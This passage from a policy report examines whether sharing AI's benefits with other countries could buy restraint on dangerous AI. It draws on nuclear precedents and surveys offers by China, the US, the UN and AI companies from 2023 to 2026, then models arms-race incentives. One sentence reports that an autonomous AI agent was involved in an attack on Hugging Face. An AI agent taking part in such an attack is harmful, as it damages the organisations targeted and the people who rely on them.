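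The comparison is not exact, because an old chip still works. Belfield suggests that makers could build in a component that would slow or stop the chip unless it regularly received signed approval from outside. A chip exporter could then disable a whole data centre, whereas Canada could not switch off CIRUS. Engineers still have to show that the component would withstand tampering. Even if it did, a government would have to trust the exporter a lot before running its hospitals or tax system on the chips.

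These designs also depend on advanced AI continuing to require huge amounts of computing power. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a given level of performance falls about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that cost $100 million to train would cost about $1 million four years later. An export ban could therefore keep a country from reaching the frontier for much longer than it could stop that country from gaining a capability that was already dangerous. Belfield accepts that his plans would be much less compelling if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, made large data centres unnecessary.

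Belfield's agency would have a double mandate, but he develops the safety half much further than the benefit-sharing half. His five phases for building the agency cover safety tests, common standards, monitoring and inspections. None sets up a programme to share benefits. For that he suggests only help with skills and infrastructure, and joint projects for the public good. The main reward is permission to buy, at the market price, chips that export controls would otherwise withhold. He defends this as an improvement on the existing controls because countries would at least know what they have to do to get the chips. Dennis and colleagues' warning about coercion still applies, and Belfield expects complaints about hierarchy, particularly from large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

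It is also unclear how much restraint the bargain would produce. Most countries can't train a frontier model, so they would give up very little by promising to regulate one. Membership might still keep them from becoming what Belfield calls "compute havens", places where companies go to escape regulation. Apart from the United States, China has the most to give up. O'Keefe leaves open whether it could join, and Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely.

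*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) outlines a coalition, led from the start by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and ban some research. Members would track AI chips and verify how their owners used them. Countries would keep the AI applications they already had, which would reassure them but give them no new benefit. This may be a more realistic approach to China, which has advanced AI of its own and would care more about whether the United States stopped too than about receiving benefits.

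Governments have so far come closer to forming a trading club than to striking a global bargain. The United States has gathered supply-chain partners in a coalition, Pax Silica. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes the coalition as tending to be transactional. China has proposed a separate World AI Cooperation Organization.

### OpenAI's proposals of 2026

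On 8 June 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, set out the company's plans for its next phase in *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). They want an international organisation to help coordinate the leading AI projects and make it possible to slow frontier development when safety work needs time to catch up. They also want to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". Five days earlier, in a policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) had listed "universal prosperity" among its principles.

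The personal AGI is a more specific benefit than anything in the 2018 charter, but Altman and Pachocki do not say who would pay for it, how capable it would be, or whether people in countries that refused to cooperate would get it. They treat the organisation and the benefit as separate goals.

Altman connected them three weeks later in the Financial Times. He proposed a US-led forum that would set standards, assess risks and make the technology available to countries and companies "that participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). He named the IAEA as one template. The exchange is much the same as in Chips for Peace, except that the reward is AI models and its advocate heads a company that sells them.

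Other companies wanted something similar. At the G7 summit in France that June, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. Analysts at Brookings thought the suggestion self-serving but worth accepting, provided governments made the standards enforceable. Altman's version is vague about enforcement. Compliance would be harder to check than at an aircraft factory or an enrichment plant, which inspectors can visit, because outsiders can see very little of what happens inside a data centre. A large company might also support rules because its smaller competitors would struggle to meet them.

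### Should access come with conditions?

The best argument for unconditional sharing is that many of the benefits have little to do with the danger. Dennis and colleagues recommend starting immediately with internet infrastructure and with narrow applications for health, farming and public services, which are harder to misuse than general-purpose models. A government that can't train a frontier model can't offer much restraint in return for a crop-disease app. Withholding the app until the government passes a law on training runs would delay the help without making anyone noticeably safer.

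General-purpose models are a harder case, since the same system might help a student with chemistry and a terrorist with a weapon. But a company that hosts its model can refuse a dangerous request from any country, whether or not it has signed a treaty. Restricting how individuals use a model can therefore reduce misuse without imposing conditions on their governments. Such restrictions don't work for models with open weights, because users can remove the safeguards, and they don't stop a government from training its own dangerous model.

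Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, object to sharing on terms that the United States or China sets. They expect such sharing to strengthen the two leading powers and push other countries to choose between them. They point to global health, where countries have provided genetic material for research but usually did not receive the resulting products. They would rather have recipients design the arrangements, and suggest that India, as OpenAI's second-largest market, could demand better terms for itself and others.

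Their alternative is still mostly a list of research questions, and India's bargaining power would not automatically help Malawi. But the worry about dependence is sound. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted foreign access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company had to withdraw them. It restored Fable 5 around the start of July, SiliconANGLE reports. A few weeks is a long interruption for a ministry that uses a model to process benefit claims.

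A recipient can protect itself by keeping a second supplier or an open model in reserve, much as India turned to France for its Tarapur fuel, but such alternatives weaken the supplier's leverage. A treaty might ease that conflict by limiting the grounds for cutting off access and letting a group of members decide. O'Keefe suggests procedures to check the "unilateral impulses" of the more powerful states, though the United States would have to agree to them.

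### Is AI a global good?

People who call AI a global good usually mean that everyone ought to benefit from it. O'Keefe and colleagues, for example, want companies to pursue it for the "common, global good". Economists use "public good" more narrowly, for something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A lighthouse is the standard example. Most of what a supplier of AI can share fails at least one of these tests:

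| | Can the supplier exclude people? | Does one person's use leave less for others? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | Yes, when the provider's computers are busy |
| Open weights | Hardly, after release | No |
| Compute | Yes | Yes |

Providers of hosted models routinely exclude people. In January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Iran and Russia. Serving one more user costs little when there is spare capacity, but every answer uses chip time, so providers limit free use. At the time, Google limited users of the free programming interface for its Gemini 1.5 Pro model to 50 requests a day.

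Open weights come closest to a public good. Any number of people can copy the file without using it up, and the developer has little power to stop them, though a licence may forbid some uses. But running the model takes compute, which is a private good. A chip that is busy with one job can't do another, and its owner decides who uses it. A free model is therefore much more useful in a country with plenty of data centres than in one with unreliable electricity.

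Protection from an AI catastrophe is a better example of a global public good. If the leading countries prevent one, even countries that did nothing to help are safer, so each country is tempted to leave the effort to others. Chips for Peace and similar designs deal with this by offering countries that contribute to safety chips or hosted models, which suppliers can withhold from those that don't.

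If access to AI were a public good, it could not serve as a reward, because countries that refused the agreement would have it too. Altman's hope that everyone on Earth will have a personal AGI is therefore hard to reconcile with his proposal to make the technology available to those who follow the rules, unless everyone else gets a weaker version. Open models also limit the reward. Once any developer releases the weights of a model nearly as good as the best hosted ones, a country that loses hosted access can use that model instead, and no supplier can take it back.

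## What governments and companies have offered so far, 2023–2026

Since 2023, China, the United States, the UN and the leading AI companies have all offered to help other countries benefit from AI. None of the main offers works like the Chips for Peace proposal, in which a country would get access in return for accepting limits on dangerous AI. Most suppliers want customers or political support, and the sums are small except where the recipient pays.

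### China's initiative and its new organisation

In October 2023, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the *Global AI Governance Initiative*, which argued that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size or social system. It called for open-source AI and help for developing countries, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, presumably meaning the United States and its partners in chip controls. The initiative also recommends that everyone test AI systems according to their risk and keep them under human control, but it does not make help conditional on doing so, and it promises no specific sum.

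In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted China's resolution on AI capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills, computers and institutions to use AI. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, according to *Priorities for U.S. Participation in International AI Capacity-Building* (Okolo, 2026). China also ran workshops in Shanghai and Beijing for people from more than 40 countries.

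A year later Premier Li Qiang announced a Chinese-led body for AI cooperation, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* reported. Twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to set up this World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026), they include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, but no major Western democracy. The organisation is independent of the UN. The official account, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes the agreement's aims in general terms and mentions neither a budget nor any limit on what members may build.

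President Xi Jinping was more specific the next day. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), China will provide developing countries with 5,000 places on AI courses and seminars over five years, open cooperation centres with six regional groupings, and let 30 countries use MAZU, an AI weather-warning system. If about 130 developing countries shared the course and seminar places equally, each would get fewer than eight a year. MAZU is probably the best aid of the three, because it meets an obvious need and would be very hard to turn into a weapon.

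### Open models and the draft export controls

China's largest contribution so far has come from its companies, which have released the weights of many of their best models without requiring recipients to sign anything. Okolo reports that African researchers increasingly use models such as DeepSeek's because they are cheaper than American ones.

China gains influence in return. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, thinks the popularity of these models gives China a rare chance to make other countries dependent on its technology. She sees the new organisation as another way to do this, but wants to see more countries join before she concludes that it is gaining traction.

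The supply of open models may not last. Schaefer notes that leading models are becoming more dangerous to release, and that their rising training costs tempt companies to charge for them. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), the heads of Chinese laboratories said at the July conference where Xi spoke that the government had not pressed them to close their models, although there were already public reports that Beijing was considering export restrictions.

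On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register in advance (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026).

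If China adopts the draft, its companies could still sell hosted access freely but might need a licence to release the weights of their strongest new models. A licence requirement would reduce the risk of misuse and give Beijing something to withhold. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said in July, before the draft appeared, that it was unclear whether the talk of controls came from worry about unsafe AI or about leaking know-how, and the draft is consistent with either motive.

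### The American partnership of 2024

In September 2024 Secretary of State Antony Blinken launched the Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI with Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Together they promised more than $100 million for training, local datasets, and access to models and computing. In a statement from the U.S. Department of State, Blinken said that making AI more inclusive was in the interest of the United States and its companies, and "not an act of generosity".

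The pledges are in U.S. Department of State's *United States and Eight Companies Launch the Partnership for Global Inclusivity* (2024):

| Partner | Pledge | Form |
|---|---|---|
| State Department | $10 million, if funds were available | Foreign aid, including computing credits |
| Amazon | $10 million | Cloud credits |
| Anthropic | Up to $1 million | Access to its Claude models for government projects |
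| Google | $10 million, from larger existing programmes | Training and development projects |
| IBM | Up to $45 million by the end of 2028 | Expertise and technology |
| Meta | More than $10 million over two years | Grants, training and advertising credits for users of its open models |
| Nvidia | $10 million a year | Training |
| OpenAI | $1 million to begin with | Credits for its models |
| Microsoft | More than $12 billion over two years | Data centres, internet connections and training |

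Microsoft's $12 billion is mostly commercial investment. Excluding it, and counting one year of Nvidia's training, the pledges total about $97 million. Nearly half of that comes from IBM, which extended an earlier pledge. Much of the rest is credits for the companies' own products. These are useful to a start-up in Nairobi, but they probably cost the companies less than their face value and introduce new customers to the products.

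The partnership did not ask recipient governments for any safety restraint. It committed to safe and trustworthy AI, and the State Department separately planned $1.2 million for an AI policy framework in the Americas, but this funding was to help with regulation and was not a condition of access.

The deadline for applicants to express interest was 31 January 2025, eleven days after President Trump returned to office. By January 2026, Okolo found, the partnership's status was unclear and the US government had closed USAID, the aid agency that had run much of its digital development work. Some of the companies' training and credits may well have reached people anyway, since several of the programmes predated the partnership.

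American public investment had produced more. In December 2024 the US International Development Finance Corporation joined Google and the Finnish investor Finnfund in a $90 million investment in Cassava Technologies, an African company. The corporation also has $300 million invested in Cassava's data-centre subsidiary. Okolo prefers this model because Africans own the infrastructure and gain experience running it. The money is an investment, so the corporation expects it back.

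### From aid to exports

The Trump administration replaced this approach with the American AI Exports Program, set up in July 2025 to sell complete packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the end of June 2026, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). In November the Commerce Department chose 33 consortia, led by 19 companies including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs* (2026). The administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence", or SI, so the programme is now American SI Exports.

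The chosen consortia get faster reviews of their export licences, and American officials will offer the consortia's packages to foreign buyers as what the U.S. Department of Commerce calls a "menu". The programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains. Its officials want the world's AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values", so the programme openly seeks market share and alignment with the United States.

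Not much of this is likely to count as benefit sharing. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warn in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the programme could approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. A faster licence helps a buyer only because the United States requires a licence.

The United States tightened some of those requirements in the same month. A new rule restricts sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

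A week later Qatar got a large exception of its own. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) describes authorisation for up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Qatar's national AI company can have up to 100,000, and the other 200,000 are for data centres in Qatar that American companies operate. The buyers must control physical and remote access and check who their customers are, and American officials will monitor compliance.

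These are the firmest conditions in any of the offers. Like the rules on a safeguarded reactor, they govern who may use the equipment, and someone checks compliance. But the announcement does not limit what Qatar may train with its chips or require safety tests of the resulting models. Qatar also pays tens of billions of dollars, so the United States is selling it permission to buy the chips. Belfield proposed a similar arrangement with stronger safety terms.

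### The UN and the New Delhi summit

The UN offers poorer countries a place in discussions about AI governance more than it offers money or computers. In August 2025 the General Assembly created an international scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to every UN member. The Dialogue first met in Geneva in July 2026. Governments can use it to compare policies and publicise their needs, but it has no computing power to distribute and no authority to make anyone contribute.

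India hosted an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first to be held in a developing country since the series began in Britain in 2023. About ninety governments and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed its declaration, which supported wider access to AI's basic resources through a voluntary, non-binding charter. UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked at the summit for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills, data and affordable computing in developing countries.

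The summit's promises have the same weakness as Article IV of the NPT. Governments agreed that access should widen, but not on how much each would pay. In a more practical example, the Indian government uses taxpayers' money to rent out thousands of AI chips at subsidised prices to start-ups and researchers it chooses within India.

### Companies' country programmes

In May 2025 OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with building data centres, versions of ChatGPT adapted to local needs, and support for start-ups. In return, it hoped partner countries would invest in Stargate, its data-centre project in the United States. The company presents the programme as a way to spread "democratic AI", so the offer combines investment with political alignment. Its first big foreign project was a planned one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, whose owners have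 little need for aid.

Smaller programmes reach ordinary users. Estonia agreed with OpenAI in 2025 to provide ChatGPT to secondary-school pupils, and later that year OpenAI gave Indians a free year of a cheap subscription. Both widen access quickly, but a company can start charging once people rely on its product.

Large investments in poor countries are much slower to arrive. Microsoft announced a $1 billion data-centre project in Kenya in 2024, with the first part due to open in May 2026. In January 2026, Okolo, citing the news outlet Semafor, reported that construction had not started. A listed company cannot justify an investment of that size on government contracts alone, and Kenya has fewer paying customers than Abu Dhabi.

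Some public funding also depends on customers paying a share. In November 2025 the State Department offered Zipline, an American company, up to $150 million to expand medical drone deliveries in Africa if African governments signed contracts worth $400 million. Those governments would pay nearly three-quarters of the total, which many may be unable to afford.

### The Security Council meeting and the Manchester Compact

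On 23 September 2026, France brought the heads of several AI companies before the UN Security Council. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring the capabilities and risks of frontier systems, and for fast reporting of incidents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for a ban on using AI to build biological weapons, ways to verify commitments by governments and companies, and common tests for misuse and loss of control. Both also talked about spreading the benefits. But as reported in Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), neither offered access as a reward for following the standards, which Altman had done in June.

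Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, rejected new global governance of AI but told allies and partners that the United States wanted them "to share in the benefits of this technology". Trump had told the UN General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026).

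China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open models and said every country should be free to choose its own AI technology. He warned against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing others to take sides. Clément Delangue, whose company Hugging Face distributes open models, argued for open tools so that a few companies and countries would not hold all the power. He also wanted more disclosure, after an autonomous AI agent was involved in an attack on his company in July.

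The companies asked for restraint but offered nothing in return, while the two leading governments offered benefits with no request for restraint. The company heads also have a credibility problem. ABC News pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since they called for the industry to "pace the frontier".

Britain has since tried to turn the request for standards into an agreement. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

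Like China's 2023 initiative, the compact would cover both safety and benefits. It is still a proposal, and Britain has not promised chips, models or money to countries that sign. The United States, a G20 member, opposes new global rules, so Britain may have to accept principles rather than rules. Fast-growing members such as India and Brazil could reasonably ask what they would get in return for accepting independent checks.

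### What suppliers ask for in return

| Offer | Asked of recipients | Safety restraint? | Delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's training places and MAZU | Nothing formal; goodwill | No | Due over five years |
| Chinese open models | Nothing formal; wide use | No | Already in use |
| US partnership of 2024 | Projects that suit the partners' aims | No | Unclear |
| US export programme | Purchases of American technology | No general requirement | Consortia chosen |
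| US chip deal with Qatar | Payment, security and customer checks | Partly, on who uses the chips | Exports authorised |
| UN Dialogue | Attendance | No | First meeting held |
| Companies' programmes | Future customers, sometimes investment | Rules for users, not governments | Some access; data centres slower |

Competition helps explain the lack of safety conditions. As with reactors in the 1950s, a supplier that sets strict terms can lose customers to one that does not. Okolo cites research by RAND, an American think tank, on how China emphasises respect for sovereignty in its dealings with Africa, and she thinks this helps make Chinese partnerships attractive.

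The threat of losing access can still change a country's behaviour. Okolo reports that Malaysia tightened its controls on smuggling AI chips to China, in part to avoid American restrictions. This was a kind of restraint by a country that wanted to keep buying chips, but it helped the United States compete with China more directly than it made anyone's AI safer.

### The sums beside private investment

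Fudan University's *Advancing Inclusive AI Development through Global Governance* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, as saying that worldwide AI-related investment is approaching $1 trillion in 2026. At that rate, investors spend $100 million, the headline figure of the 2024 partnership, in less than an hour. They spend the equivalent of Guterres's $3 billion fund in about a day.

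The comparison is a little unfair, because most of the trillion goes into data centres that investors expect to earn a profit, some of them in developing countries. A few million dollars could also pay for a useful crop-advice service in several languages. But $100 million is roughly what it cost to train a single leading model in 2022, and the IAEA's technical cooperation programme receives more than that every year. Sums on this scale can help people use and learn about AI, but cannot make their countries independent of its suppliers.

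### What recipients say they want

Many of these countries ask for independence. Okolo finds that AI strategies in Africa, Latin America and Asia call for local research, trained people, regulators and institutions, and that India, Kenya, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates all stress digital sovereignty, meaning control over their own technology and data. She criticises the American focus on exports because buying a finished package does little for these goals. Most of these countries do not expect to make their own chips, so they still want foreign hardware and investment.

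Poorer countries also want a say in the rules. Cameroon's minister of posts and telecommunications, Minette Libom Li Likeng, said in Shanghai that global governance must not marginalise developing countries. Sri Lanka's deputy minister for the digital economy, Eranga Weeraratne, asked for rules that would narrow the gap with rich countries within a safe and controllable environment. Both were guests at a Chinese conference and were quoted in a Chinese newspaper, so they were unlikely to criticise the host's offer. But poorer countries have said similar things elsewhere, and some see safety as their concern too. At the UN in September, Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, warned that hesitation over AI could end in catastrophe.

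Many governments would rather not choose between the two main suppliers, the United States and China. Malaysia has said it wants to work with both, and Indonesia helped found the Chinese-led organisation without giving up American technology. Having a second supplier also helps a country bargain.

The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will take part in international rules only if they get a share of the benefits. Developing countries made much the same demand during the NPT negotiations. This time they are asking before there is a treaty to sign, and they could hold out for specific amounts and dates.

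## Which lessons carry over from nuclear technology to AI

Poorer countries may win firmer promises on AI than the NPT gave them. Even then, suppliers will get restraint in return only if they offer something scarce and can take it away again. AI resembles nuclear technology in some of the respects that made such bargains hold or fail, and differs sharply in others:

| | Nuclear technology | Advanced AI | Effect on a bargain |
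|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Fissile material | Advanced chips | Helps, as long as leading models need many chips |
| Separating safe from dangerous uses | Fairly easy for power stations, hard for enrichment plants | Easy for narrow tools, hard for general-purpose models | Mostly hurts |
| Detecting violations | Inspectors can measure the material | Large data centres are visible, but their computations are not | Hurts |
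| Cost of copying | Years of work and a lot of money | Almost nothing for someone who has the weights | Hurts badly |
| Ownership | Governments at first | Private companies | Mixed |
| Withdrawing help | Possible for fuel, hardly possible for reactors | Immediate for hosted models, slow for chips, impossible for open weights | Depends on the form of help |

### Scarce chips and easily copied models

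Chips are the best reason to borrow from nuclear arms control. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States has acquired 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 percent in the first half of 2026 (何, 2026, *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*). China has about 18 percent of the chips but only about 10 percent of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker.

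Chip production is also very concentrated. Belfield notes that between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the dual-use goods on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list, while only one to three companies carry out many of the steps in making AI chips. India could turn to France when the United States cut off its reactor fuel, but a country that loses access to the best AI chips has no comparable supplier to turn to.

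Chips are harder to find than uranium, however, because they are not radioactive. The largest data centres are easy to spot, but Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that some 60 of them, a few still under construction, account for only about 27 percent of the world's AI computing power. Inspectors who watched only those sites could catch the biggest training runs if developers still needed to train in one place, but they would miss most of the chips.

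The comparison between nuclear technology and AI is weakest on copying. Someone who steals a bomb design still has to get the plutonium, whereas someone who copies a model's weights needs only computers to run it. Many companies give their weights away. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how long ago a publicly available closed model first matched the score of the best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026, the gap was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, and 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

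Other measures give similar results. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the usual gap at about four months in September. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the gap for hacking at six to seven months. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so their true lead is longer than any of these figures. It is still very short compared with the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted four years.

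One advantage of AI over nuclear technology is that a company hosting a model can answer one request and refuse the next. Canada had no such control over the reactor it built for India, which could still make plutonium when India's intentions changed. Narrow AI tools for crops or weather are closer to the Multilateral Fund's factory equipment because they have almost no harmful use.

### The two conditions applied to AI

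In the model set out at the start, a state joins an arrangement if *pB* − *R* > *V*, and complies if *qL* > *V* + *S*. The benefit *B*, the loss from being caught *L*, and the help to a forbidden programme *S* depend heavily on what the supplier shares:

| | *B*, benefit of joining | *L*, what the supplier can take away | *S*, help to a forbidden programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | High, if the model is well ahead of open ones | High | Low, if the host blocks misuse |
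| Open weights | None, since non-members get them too | None | High, if the model is dangerous |
| Chip exports | High | Future chips, and perhaps repairs | High in large numbers |
| Share of the proceeds | Whatever the supplier pays | Future payments | Low, unless the money buys chips |

Hosted access looks best for restraint because the provider can stop it at once, but the fear of a cut-off lowers *p*, the chance of delivery. The provider may also be able to see what a ministry asks the model, which raises *R*, the burden of accepting the terms. The American restrictions on two Anthropic models in June 2026 have probably made these worries harder to dismiss. Promising a period of notice before a cut-off would reassure customers, though the provider would lose some leverage.

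A supplier that releases a model's weights openly has no leverage over the states that use it, and the release also weakens other suppliers' leverage. In the earlier invented example, the benefit was 10, and the state joined because joining was worth 6 and going alone was worth only 5. If an open model already provides half of that benefit, the hosted model adds only 5. Joining is then worth 0.8 × 5 − 2 = 2, and the state stays out.

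Open models also weaken the incentive to comply. The state in the example had a 0.5 chance of being caught and would lose 12 if it was. If an open model could replace enough of the lost access to reduce that loss to 8, the expected loss would fall from 6 to 4. That is less than the 5 the state could gain by going alone, so it would cheat even if the hosted model gave its programme no help.

The value of a three-month lead depends on the use. It could matter a great deal for finding flaws in a bank's software before attackers do, but it hardly matters for translating health leaflets.

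Exported chips fall in between. They keep working after a quarrel but soon make up a smaller share of the world's computing power. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. A shipment equal to 1 percent of one quarter's sales would equal 0.4 percent of a quarter's sales a year later and 0.16 percent after two years. Within a year or two, a cut-off would therefore hurt a country that wants to stay near the frontier.

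### When sharing makes a race more dangerous

A recipient may also be a rival. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that compete to be the first to use a powerful technology, where using it too early can cause a disaster that harms both. The game goes in rounds:

1. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3. In the case that matters here, the leader is at 2 and the laggard at 1.
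2. Both states decide whether to deploy the technology, and in which version. The most powerful version a state can build is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster, than a weaker version that the state understands better.
3. If nobody wins and nothing goes wrong, each state has some chance of moving up a level, and they play another round.
4. A state that reaches level 3 can win with no risk of disaster.

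If there is a disaster, each state loses 1. Otherwise the winner loses nothing and the loser loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1. Stafford and colleagues call *e* enmity, and it measures how bad it would be for a state if the other one won.

The laggard has only one version to deploy, and that version is risky because it is at the limit of what the laggard knows. If learning is slow, the laggard's choice comes down roughly to comparing the harm it expects from the leader's next attempt with the risk of its own. Suppose the leader is using a version with a 1 percent chance of disaster and a 13 percent chance of winning, and the laggard's version has an 11 percent chance of disaster. The laggard gambles if

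0.01 + 0.13*e* > 0.11

which means if *e* is above about 0.77. A laggard that would hate to lose takes the risk, and a laggard that could live with losing waits.

Solving the whole game gives the chance that it eventually ends in disaster. These results use numbers close to those in one of Stafford and colleagues' illustrations, with a 1 percent chance of learning per round. The second column is the chance that an attempt with the basic version ends the race, whether in victory or disaster:

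| Enmity *e* | Basic version ends the race | Does the laggard deploy while behind? | Disaster, starting with a gap | Disaster, once the laggard has caught up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | No | 0% | 0% |
| 0.15 | 14% | No | 3.4% | 6.8% |
| 0.5 | 14% | No | 6.7% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 14% | Yes | 41% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 11.5% | No | 8.1% | 8.1% |

When enmity is low (0.15), both states hold back while there is a gap, and both start deploying if the laggard catches up. A leader that shared its technology would double the risk of disaster. When enmity is high (0.9), the laggard is already deploying despite the risk, and catching up would let it compete using a version it understands better. Sharing enough to close the gap would then cut the risk of disaster from 41 percent to about 7 percent.

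Partial help to a bitter rival is the most dangerous kind. In the last row, the basic version works slightly less well, so the laggard sees no point in gambling on it and waits. If help raises that version's chance of ending the race from 11.5 to 14 percent, the laggard gambles, and the risk of disaster rises from 8 to 41 percent. To avoid this, a supplier would have to know how hostile and how capable its rival is, and governments are often wrong about both.

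Even sharing safety research can backfire. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, with enmity at 0.3, two states avoid the most powerful version of the technology when its chance of disaster is just above 20 percent. If research lowers that chance to just below 17 percent, they use it at every stage, and the overall risk rises. When enmity is high, states may already be using the most powerful version, in which case making it safer lowers the overall risk.

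Some experimental evidence supports the idea of a reckless laggard. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. They also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. A laboratory game cannot establish how a government would behave, and the experiment did not test whether sharing technology would calm the race. Stafford and colleagues warn against using their model as a general argument for widening or narrowing gaps between great powers, and think reducing enmity may work better.

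### Sharing the proceeds instead

Money is one way to do that without passing on any technical knowledge. A state that expects a share of the winner's profits has less to lose by coming second, so its *e* falls. In the table, when there is a gap, lowering *e* from 0.9 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 41 to about 7 percent, with no change in what either state knows. Dennis and colleagues make the same argument in words, but add that the lagging state must believe the promise.

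Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, model a leader that wants a laggard to stop working towards a transformative form of AI. The leader can share some of its older discoveries or pay the laggard. If it pays, it keeps its new discoveries to itself and the gap widens. Eventually the laggard is too far behind to re-enter the race, and the leader has no reason to go on paying. The laggard can foresee this and would quit the deal before that point. The leader, expecting it to quit, would stop paying even earlier. The same reasoning applies at every earlier stage, so they never make the deal.

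Sharing discoveries avoids this problem because the laggard keeps pace and can always threaten to start racing again. But the leader will share only if the laggard is close enough to be a threat, and the laggard will accept only if it is too far behind to think it has a good chance of winning. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard prefers to race, and if the lead is three or more, the leader prefers to race.

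In this model, payments sometimes work where sharing discoveries does not. They tend to fail when ordinary advances come quickly but the decisive breakthrough is still far off. Hosted access may have the same weakness as payments, since the laggard can use the technology without learning how to make it. To make its promised payments credible, a leader would have to put them beyond its own control, for instance by giving an independent trustee shares in its AI companies, though a determined government could still seize the shares.

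Money also compensates only for economic losses. If a government fears that its rival will use AI to disable its nuclear forces, a dividend will not reassure it much.

### Objections to the nuclear comparison

Many researchers think the whole comparison between nuclear technology and AI is misleading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and sets out the main criticisms of the comparison.

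One objection to the comparison is that a nuclear weapon is a narrow military device, while AI has uses throughout the economy. This is a good objection to comparing AI with bombs, but a weaker one if the comparison is with all nuclear technology, including power stations and cancer treatment. AI's wider usefulness probably makes access to it a stronger inducement than access to reactors was. It also makes the threat to withdraw access more coercive.

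Critics also point out that software is intangible and hard to inspect. Hatz cites Mauricio Baker, who argues that verification could become about as manageable as it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors focus on chips and governments develop the methods early. That answers the objection for large training runs, but not for a finished model that someone has copied. Sastry and colleagues, whose study is also in the review, find no direct nuclear parallel for the release of weights.

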